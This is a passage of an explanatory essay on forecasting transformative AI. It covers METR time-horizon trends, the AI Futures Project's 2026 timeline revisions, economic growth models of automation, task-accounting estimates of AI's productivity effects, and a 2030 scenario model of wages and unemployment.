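The forecasters reply that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, so the trend line must bend upwards at some point. This argument is reasonable, but it does not show when the bend will come, and it could come long after AI has automated coding. Users who disagree with the forecasters can choose an exponential trend in the model, or a slower one.

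The data are inconclusive. In August 2025 a reader in the same LessWrong thread took GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of that year. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours early in 2026, so the curve was off by only a few months. But Kokotajlo doubts that the recent speed-up comes from easier doublings, because scores on other tests also began rising faster. He thinks it more likely came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, from 2024. They cannot keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of their training computation. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, also predicts slower growth for this reason.

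Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Going from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from one month to two. A curve that accelerates in hours might therefore be steady in ability, or the reverse.

### The forecasts of 2026

The project has revised its forecasts three times in 2026. The later ones assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

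| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (*AI 2027* model) | 2027 to 2028 |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder (new model, Lifland's inputs) | end of 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder (Kokotajlo) | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder (Kokotajlo) | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (Kokotajlo) | about the end of 2028 |
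| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (all the forecasters) | 2027 |

The April figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved Lifland's date by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but they changed their method, partly because people disagreed so strongly about whether doublings get easier. The new method gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In its simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially.

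In August, Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2, with uplift minus one doubling every five months, and expected fully automated coding at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts fully automated coding in May 2028. Requiring an uplift of 32 instead would add less than four months. The starting value matters more, since starting at 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030. That is the low end of a METR study, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. His estimate of 2 draws partly on a survey of Anthropic's employees, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

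The November revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this estimate puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed.

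This is a large change to base on one company's data, most of which outsiders cannot check. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra, who now works at METR, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent.

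### Extrapolating revenue

Extrapolating revenue is much simpler and does not depend on any test. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. Revenue would have to grow 5,000-fold to reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the present world economy. At the same growth rate, that would take ln 5,000 / ln 4.1 = 6.0 years, until the end of 2031. If revenue tripled each year, it would take 7.8 years, and if it doubled, 12.3.

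The calculation is hard to take literally. A year before the end, revenue would still be only $24 trillion, so three-quarters of the total would have to be added in the final year. Revenue also differs from output, because a company's sales include the cost of the chips and electricity it buys from others. Every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off. Kokotajlo gives the method some weight but trusts it less than the model.

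A close fit to past data can't show when growth will level off. Suppose AI revenue is following an S-shaped curve that starts at the same growth rate as an exponential but flattens out at $5 trillion. After two years it would be $316 billion, compared with $336 billion on the exponential path, and few people would notice the difference. After four years it would be $2.7 trillion instead of $5.7 trillion. Similarly, METR says it doesn't fit an S-shaped curve to time horizons because, while growth shows no sign of slowing, small changes in the data produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

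The AI Futures Project argues for extrapolating METR's trend for at least a few more years, using the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. This rule has the same weakness as Laplace's rule.

### From test tasks to paid work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR defines a two-hour task by what a new employee, rather than someone who knows the project, could finish in two hours. It also found that AI does much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the human times come from a very small and biased sample.

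Choosing different tasks can also lengthen the horizon. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50 percent horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

Data from inside AI companies suggest the opposite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of real research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the logarithmic midpoints of these ranges gives a 50 percent horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These figures are rough because each curve rests on two points, but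 Naam also estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI, and nine minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

On this evidence, AI has become much better at completing long tasks some of the time, but only slightly better at completing short ones reliably. An employer who has to check every result gains more from reliability on short tasks than from occasional success on long ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general ability.

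METR has also tried measuring research ability in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI system and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets, AI is the better value. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 on each 1 percent gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, enough to pay a researcher for 22 hours at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour.

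## Growth models in which machines replace labour

If AI systems could do most people's jobs, firms could expand their workforce by building machines. No economy has ever worked that way, so economists use growth models to calculate what would happen. In many of these models, growth becomes very fast because investment can increase labour as well as capital.

### Why capital alone is not enough

In the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956, people save a share *s* of output *Y* and invest it, while a fraction δ of the capital stock *K* wears out each year. Capital therefore grows at the rate

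*s* × *Y*/*K* − δ

Suppose people save 20 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year. Capital then grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. With a fixed number of workers and no change in technology, output grows more slowly than capital, so output per dollar of capital falls. When it reaches 25 cents, saving only replaces worn-out capital, and growth stops. If output follows the bakery's formula at σ = 1, capital is by then 2.2 times its initial level, but output is only 37 percent higher. Doubling the saving rate would eventually raise output by another 59 percent before growth stopped again.

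### Capital that does the work of labour

Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. Doubling the machines then doubles output, just as doubling the ovens and the bakers together did, so output per unit of capital no longer falls. Output becomes *Y* = *A* × *K*, where *A* now stands for output per unit of capital, and the economy grows at the rate

*s* × *A* − δ

for as long as people keep saving. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they last revised in September 2025, describe *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With the same 20 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, the results are as follows.

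| Output per unit of capital | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | – |
| 0.4 | 3% | 23 years |
| 0.75 | 10% | 7 years |
| 1.5 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1.75 | 30% | 2.6 years |

Replacing labour with machines removes diminishing returns, but growth is fast only if the machines are also cheap relative to what they produce. The default inputs of Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) put the world's capital at $450 trillion and its output at $110 trillion a year, or 24 cents per dollar of capital. An economy of machines that produced no more than that per dollar would not grow.

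Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how cheap. They assume that technology stands still and that people invest in both ordinary capital and AI workers, each of which does the work of an average American. Growth then exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit on the cost of an AI worker is about $15,000. The estimate of the actual cost uses the same brain speed as Cotra, 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. A dollar of hardware provided about 2 × 10^18 operations a year in 2023, so an AI worker as efficient as the brain would cost $15,000, almost exactly the limit.

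Small changes in the inputs therefore reverse the answer. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000, and people would have to save all their output to meet the condition. But if hardware prices kept falling at the same rate, they would close that gap in about eight years. The $15,000 figure also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of around $100,000 for an industrial welding robot. If every AI worker needed one, people would have to save 83 percent of output. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production would lower the price, but physical work could still keep growth well below what the cost of computation alone would allow.

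### Automation with and without an explosion

Near-complete automation can also leave growth and labour's share of income unchanged. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show this with a model in which production requires many tasks that substitute poorly for one another. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. If a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks becomes automatable each year, output per person eventually grows at the rate

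θ / (1 − σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ = 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year produces 2 percent growth. As their tasks become fewer, the same workers can do more of each one, and these are the tasks that limit output.

Suppose also that a dollar of capital would produce a dollar of output a year if machines did everything. With 20 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, capital's share of income then settles at 35 percent and labour's at 65 percent, even though the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero. This is an example of Baumol's cost disease. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on whatever still needs human work.

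On this account, AI could continue two centuries of automation without changing the growth rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) expects AI, at a minimum, to continue the past century's transformation, and adds that one can certainly argue that this time is different.

The result holds only if automation is slow enough. In the example, once more than 7.5 percent of the remaining tasks become automatable each year, people can't build machines fast enough to do them all. Labour is then no longer the scarce input, and growth depends on saving, as in the *Y* = *A* × *K* economy. Long-run growth cannot exceed 15 percent a year unless the machines improve.

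Aghion and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of explosive growth and work out when each would occur. In the milder kind, growth rises without limit but remains finite at every date. In the other, output becomes infinite at a particular date, as in Roodman's equation. Full automation of production is enough for the milder kind if technology keeps improving. If *A* starts at 0.4 and rises by 2 percent a year, growth is 5 percent at first, 13 percent after 35 years and 29 percent after 70. Growth of this kind can therefore take more than 70 years to become explosive in Davidson's sense.

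For output to become infinite at a finite date, machines must also do research, which would restart the loop between output and ideas. Aghion and colleagues show that if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, automating half the tasks in production and half in research can suffice, if past discoveries help researchers enough. Trammell found an error in the last step of their proof and corrected it, and Charles Jones's annotated copy of the chapter links to another correction by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. If the elasticity is below one, machines must be able to do every task.

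An AI that rapidly improved its own intelligence would not necessarily make output explode. Production also requires physical tasks, so the effect on output would depend on how much a superhuman intelligence could speed up innovation in those tasks.

### Growth, labour's share and wages

Machines can drive growth on their own even if they are imperfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek show that an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one is enough, and that labour's share of income then falls towards zero. For example, if income from machines starts at 40 percent of the total and grows by 25 percent a year while workers' earnings stay the same, labour's share falls from 60 to 14 percent in ten years.

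The effect on wages is much less certain. Trammell and Korinek obtain the following results for automated production, assuming that inventors switch from making workers more productive to improving machines.

| Machines and workers | Growth | Labour's share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close but imperfect substitutes | keeps accelerating | falls to zero | rise ever faster |
| Perfect substitutes | keeps accelerating | falls to zero | stagnate |
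| Close substitutes, with limited natural resources | higher but steady | falls to zero | may rise or fall |
| Perfect substitutes, with limited natural resources | higher but steady | falls to zero | fall to zero |
| Substitutes in making machines, but less so in making consumer goods | keeps accelerating | may stay constant | rise ever faster |

Trammell and Korinek compare machines that substitute perfectly for human workers to immigrants with the same skills as the existing population, who leave wages unchanged once investment has caught up with the larger workforce. If people remain even slightly different from machines, an abundance of machines makes human work more valuable.

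Better robots can also lower wages by drawing investment away from the equipment that workers use. In a model with one sector run by robots and another that combines workers with equipment, wages rise only if

growth in workers' productivity > α/(1 − α) × growth in robots' productivity

where α is capital's share of income in the workers' sector. If α is 40 percent and robots improve by 3 percent a year, the technology that workers use has to improve by more than 2 percent a year to keep wages from falling.

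Natural resources matter for growth as well as wages. If their share of income stays at 5 percent, long-run growth is the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05. Progress of 1 percent a year then produces 20 percent growth, compared with 1.5 percent in an economy where capital receives a third of income and machines cannot replace labour. But if other inputs cannot easily replace natural resources, the resource share will rise as resources become scarcer, until they limit output. Trammell and Korinek do not expect this soon, because the share is below 5 percent today and not noticeably rising.

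In Trammell and Korinek's model, full automation does not require robots to become cheaper. *GATE*'s default figures are $125,000 of capital per worker worldwide and a 35 percent share of income for capital. With these figures, a robot that could do any worker's job, and lasted as long as other equipment, would be worth building at any price below about $230,000. That limit rises with wages, so if engineers can build such a robot at all, it will eventually become profitable, though this could take a very long time.

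The statistics show no sign of such a change so far. But Trammell and Korinek say that if AI automates research before production, the change could come with very little warning in the economic data.

### GATE: from investment to automation

The formulas so far take machine labour as given. *GATE* calculates how quickly it could appear, using three linked modules.

The AI development module converts spending into effective compute. The money can pay for chips or for research on better chips and algorithms. Better algorithms make every chip more useful, including those already in use, while better designs improve only new chips. Expanding chip production quickly costs disproportionately more than expanding it slowly, and about 30 percent of the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Progress in both chips and algorithms slows as it approaches a ceiling.

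In the automation module, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of the effective compute used for training. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first noticeable effects, as in Davidson's takeoff model, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start. "Digital workers" run on the computation that training does not use. Harder tasks need more computation per worker, especially when training has been insufficient.

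The macroeconomic module combines human and digital workers with ordinary capital. Tasks are complements, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the work that people still do limits output. Each year an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximise people's welfare over time. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop. More output pays for more computation, which automates more tasks and raises output again.

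In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) write that two results surprised them and changed their views, one of which was how little automation the model needs for fast growth. In the default simulation, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, although passing 30 percent growth takes 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They had expected the remaining human work to hold growth back more. These growth rates occur during a rapid transition, however, and would not last if automation stopped there.

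Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles to growth at once. The planner underestimates the returns to research by a factor of ten, believes there is a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks, and can't move displaced workers to other tasks. Growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent around full automation.

The scale of investment was also surprising. The planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Such spending can pay off in the model because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that did all their work could capture much of that value. Adding uncertainty and an underestimate of research returns to the model reduces the initial investment only from 24 to 15 percent of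 world output.

Potlogea and Ho treat the gap between the planner's spending and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they allow that investors may see something the model leaves out. The gap is at least as good a reason to doubt the model's dates, since the fast growth depends on the planner's level of spending. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

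Some of the model's omissions make it too optimistic about growth and others too pessimistic. It omits competing firms, shortages of training data, and the distinction between office work and physical work that needs robots. It also omits AI's effect on research in other fields, which would raise growth, and the possibility that AI software improves itself much faster than the economy grows. Potlogea and Ho conclude that it is unreasonable to be nearly certain either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

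### How strong are the objections?

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why AI that can replace workers might not cause explosive growth. They judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent such growth, but three deserve closer examination.

Governments could restrict AI by limiting large training runs, or by requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold worldwide for decades, given the military and economic advantages of breaking them. Training will also become cheaper and harder to monitor. As a precedent, they cite England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which were meant to stop its industrial technology from spreading abroad. Smugglers evaded the bans from the 1780s, and the government gave up in the 1840s. This shows how hard it is to keep a technology from other countries, but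 it is weaker evidence about rules on domestic use, which professional groups would have strong reasons to defend.

Land and energy must eventually limit growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether they would do so before growth speeds up another tenfold. They start with a variant of Laplace's rule, which suggests a 40 percent chance that a new bottleneck would come first, because growth sped up roughly thirtyfold after the farming era before population growth became a bottleneck. They then lower this estimate, because sunlight delivers about a thousand times the energy people use, and buildings and roads cover only 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. That leaves room for output to grow about a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency, enough for 17 or 18 years of growth at 30 percent a year. But this would mean building on practically all habitable land,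 including farms and forests, so sustaining growth for that long would depend on using land much more efficiently.

Automation could also happen too slowly. If it raised output 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12 percent a year. To average 30 percent, the same increase would have to happen within 35 years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible delay between AI's first large economic effects and full automation. They add that growth would be fastest near the end, because the last tasks to be automated are the ones limiting output. Their estimate of the delay rests mainly on how quickly effective compute grows, but firms may take longer to reorganise around AI, as factory owners did with electricity.

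Several weak objections can add up to a strong one. If five independent obstacles each had a 15 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be only a 44 percent chance that none of them did. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the obstacles are not independent, since highly capable AI would help overcome all of them, so the combined risk is lower than this calculation suggests. But the models also describe conditions far outside anything economists have measured. Weighing these points, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, and regard any probability below 20 percent as unreasonably low. Someone who thinks such AI has a 60 percent chance of arriving early enough to cause explosive growth this century would, using their central estimate, put the probability of that growth at about 30 percent.

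## Adding up effects task by task

Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate depends on AI that can do nearly all human work. Economists estimating what AI will add to output in the next ten years usually start instead from the jobs people have now. They list the tasks in each job, estimate which ones AI can make cheaper and by how much, and add up the savings. The economists Haskel and Corrado call this "task accounting". The estimates they cite, most of which use this method, range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. The method makes it easy to see which inputs people disagree about.

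### Hulten's theorem

Suppose kneading accounts for 5 percent of a bakery's costs, and a new machine makes kneading 20 percent cheaper. The bakery's costs fall by 5 percent × 20 percent, or 1 percent, so the same money makes about 1 percent more bread. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that the same calculation works for a whole economy:

TFP gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (share of total cost × proportional cost saving)

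Cheaper kneading might also lead the bakery to switch to breads that need more of it, but this hardly matters when the change is small. A firm that already produces at the lowest possible cost has chosen its mix so that a slight shift in either direction saves nothing. Adjusting the mix therefore adds only a small fraction of an already small saving, so the formula needs no elasticity of substitution or map of supply chains. It does assume competitive markets, where the price of a task reflects what it contributes.

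For AI, economists usually write the formula as a product of four numbers:

TFP gain ≈ exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labour share

The exposed share is the part of the economy made up of tasks that AI could speed up. The profitable share is the fraction of those tasks where using AI is worth the money. The cost saving applies only to labour, so the last term is labour's share of the value of the work.

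### One formula, two totals

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) and *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) use this formula and get totals that differ by a factor of ten. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both papers' inputs and lets readers substitute their own.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
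| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |
| TFP gain per year (percentage points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 10 |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences all change the result in the same direction, and they multiply. Acemoglu's 2024 draft used a labour share of 57 percent, which is why its total was 0.71 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the draft, calls a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year plausible. That rate is close to Aghion and Bunel's result and ten times Acemoglu's.

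The largest difference is in the exposed share. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study that rated individual tasks by whether a language model could greatly reduce the time they take. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study that looked at the abilities people use at work. That study did not weight its results by GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that weighting would make little difference.

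Both papers base the profitable share on research into computer vision, which found that AI was worth its cost in 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu keeps this figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes AI will get no cheaper. Computing costs have been falling by about 22 percent a year, and at that rate the share reaches about 50 percent after ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach 80 percent.

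The estimate of cost savings comes from a handful of trials. Acemoglu averages a 14 percent gain for customer service staff and a 40 percent gain for people doing professional writing. Aghion and Bunel use a gain of about 25 percent for the customer service staff, which they reached as they got used to the tool. They also add a trial in which programmers gained 56 percent, which Acemoglu leaves out because it tested a very narrow task. These averages mix two kinds of measurement. The writers finished in 40 percent less time, which means 67 percent more output per hour, whereas the customer service figures already measure output per hour.

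Aghion and Bunel argue more convincingly about falling costs, but Acemoglu has better evidence on exposure. Combining his exposed share with their other three inputs gives a gain of 2.3 percent over ten years, which is more than three times his total and a third of theirs. When Aghion and Bunel use the lowest and highest values they find in the literature, their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

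More detailed versions give results nearer the top of this range. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) estimates the gains separately for 65 US industries and concludes that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. As a cross-check, Aghion and Bunel compare AI with earlier technological waves. AI would add 1.3 points a year to productivity growth if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched information technology in the United States around 2000.

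### Where the formula fails

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. The table shows how much more an economy can produce with the same resources when AI cuts the cost of tasks that make up 10 percent of spending.

| Fall in the cost of those tasks | Formula | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 6.1% | 7.2% | 10% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 15% | 26% | 90% |
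| 99% | 9.9% | 21% | 58% | 990% |

The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) barely affects the estimated total effect when task costs fall by 10 percent, but it determines the estimate when they fall by 99 percent. If σ is low, people spend a shrinking share of their money on the tasks that have become cheap, so further savings on them add less and less.

Historical estimates give a rough idea of the error's size. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, calculate that allowing for such effects almost triples the estimated damage to world output from the oil shocks of the 1970s. They also find that US TFP grew by 20 percentage points less in total between 1948 and 2014 because spending shifted towards industries with slow productivity growth.

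Acemoglu's estimate is low because he assumes that AI will make less than 5 percent of work moderately cheaper. With his inputs, even an exact calculation gives only 0.7 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and 0.9 percent at an elasticity of 2.

A more serious limitation is that the formula covers only things people already pay for. A drug that nobody has invented has no share of spending, so the formula gives it no weight, however valuable it turns out to be. It also gives no weight to new kinds of work. Acemoglu points out that some of these, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, might raise GDP while making people worse off.

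The formula also leaves out any effect of AI on research. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three earlier inventions. The light bulb saved labour and raised productivity growth only until everyone had one, and task accounting treats AI as the same kind of invention. The dynamo led to many further inventions, and the microscope made research more productive. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Acemoglu for drawing conclusions about AI's whole economic impact after leaving out its most important channels. It argues that even a modest shift in research towards computation-heavy methods could double productivity growth.

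Aghion and Bunel agree that their figure may be too low because it leaves out research. But they note that a list of millions of possible new materials is of little use until someone tests them in a laboratory. They also say the figure may be too high, because a few large companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep out new firms.

### A model of tasks, wages and job search

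A TFP estimate does not show who gains. Korinek and colleagues build the same formula into a model that also determines wages, investment and unemployment. They divide each task into instances: reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one particular contract is an instance. Firms use AI for some instances and not for others. TFP rises by about

0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

where 0.6 is labour's share of income, *m* is the share of tasks that AI affects, *d* is the share of their instances that people actually do with AI, and *a* is the productivity gain on each, in logarithms. For 2030, the substantial scenario has *m* = 0.30, *d* = 0.40 and *a* = 0.45 (a 57 percent gain). The product is 0.032, or about 3 percent. The exact solution is slightly lower because the elasticity of substitution between instances is 0.5.

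This total is the same whether AI assists workers or replaces them, but workers' pay depends on which it does. Suppose AI lowers the cost of a contract review from $100 to $64. If a lawyer does the review with AI's help, the $64 still goes to the lawyer. If AI does it alone, the $64 goes to the owners of the computers and software, so lawyers lose the whole $100 even though the economy saves only $36. New tasks for people can make up for some of this loss. The modest scenario has one new task for every two that AI automates, the substantial scenario one for every four, and the extreme scenario none.

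Wages also depend on how readily investors supply capital. If investors would build any number of data centres without a higher return, labour would be the only scarce input and workers would eventually receive the entire gain. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent. This response is half the long-run value used in an earlier study of automation, but still larger than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. Changing this assumption alone can turn a rise in the average wage into a fall.

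| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | 1% | 3% | 6% | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage, substantial scenario | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Average wage, extreme scenario | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| GDP, extreme scenario | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |

(All figures are for 2030 and compare with an economy without AI.)

The model has two groups of workers. About 62 percent are in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office work. AI affects only their tasks. As AI spreads, demand for their work falls and demand for everyone else's rises, since people in a richer economy want more construction, repairs and care. Displaced workers have to find jobs in the other group and are unemployed while they look.

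In normal times, looking for work in the other group is only 17 percent as effective as looking in one's own. Korinek and colleagues derive this value from how often job-seekers switch groups. They lower it to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician and many people would be trying to switch at once.

### The three scenarios in 2030

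| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of their instances done with AI (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| TFP, against no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, against no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, against no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, against no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
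| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP in every scenario, mainly because AI attracts investment, so readers can easily misjudge how optimistic an estimate is. The MIT Stone Center converts the TFP gains to annual rates of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points. On this measure, the substantial scenario is lower than Aghion and Bunel's central estimate of 0.68 points a year, although its GDP gain of 8.3 percent sounds much larger.

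In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers can lose pay or jobs, depending on how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that half the gap between the actual wage and the wage that would clear the market closes each year. Cognitive wages are then 11.5 percent lower than without AI. If wages adjusted at once, they would be 42 percent lower, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages hardly adjusted, they would be 2.8 percent higher, and 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

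The economy gains almost three times as much as cognitive workers lose. The government could restore their income by transferring about 9 percent of GDP to them, close to what it now spends on Social Security and Medicare together. Less productive AI could leave much less to share. Korinek and colleagues also try a case in which AI is only as productive and widespread as in the substantial scenario, but replaces workers as often as in the extreme one, creates no new tasks and has little capital available. In that case, GDP rises by 7.2 percent, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

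### What Americans expect

To see which scenario matches public expectations, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked five questions about AI and work, not for forecasts of GDP or unemployment. They then converted the answers into model inputs and ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people whose answers covered every input for 2030.

| Question | Median answer for 2030 |
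|---|---|
| How many of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, will AI do as well as a professional? | six |
| How much of what AI can do will people use it for at work? | 40% |
| How much of that will AI do on its own? | about half |
| How much time does AI save on a task that suits it? | about a third |
| How long will a worker displaced by AI take to find a job in a new occupation? | about eight months |

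In the median result, GDP is 8.6 percent higher than without AI, growth is 5.3 percent a year and unemployment is 4.6 percent, which is very close to the substantial scenario. But respondents disagree widely. The middle half of the GDP gains ranges from 3 to 19 percent, and about 30 percent of respondents think AI saves no time even on tasks that suit it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, puts about 10 percent of respondents in line with the extreme scenario.

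The match with the substantial scenario depends heavily on how the survey measured AI's ability. The typical worker in a cognitive occupation seems to expect AI to be capable of 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030, based on answers about the list of eight tasks. When asked about their own working hours, the same workers gave a median of 27 percent. That would make *m* about 0.17, lower than in the modest scenario. People may know their own jobs better than they know bookkeeping or contract law, or they may find it hard to imagine a machine replacing them. We can't tell which from the survey, so it is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do.

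### What the scenarios leave out

Leaving out rapid progress in robotics affects the projections for wages as well as output, because displaced office workers find new jobs in occupations that robots might also enter. In the extreme scenario, wages in those occupations rise by a third, but capable robots could prevent much of that rise. Korinek and Suh's longer scenarios, by contrast, continue until AI can do all work.

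The model also leaves out changes in demand. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can lead to other people losing theirs, so unemployment in a real crisis could be higher than the model shows. It leaves out spending on data centres too, which raises demand. The model does not track individual workers either. In the model, someone who moves to a new occupation immediately earns the same as everyone else there, although in reality people who change occupation after losing a job often take large pay cuts.

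Catastrophic risks from AI and political reactions to it are also missing. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* cites opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development as examples of political obstacles. Either could keep the economy from following any of the three paths.

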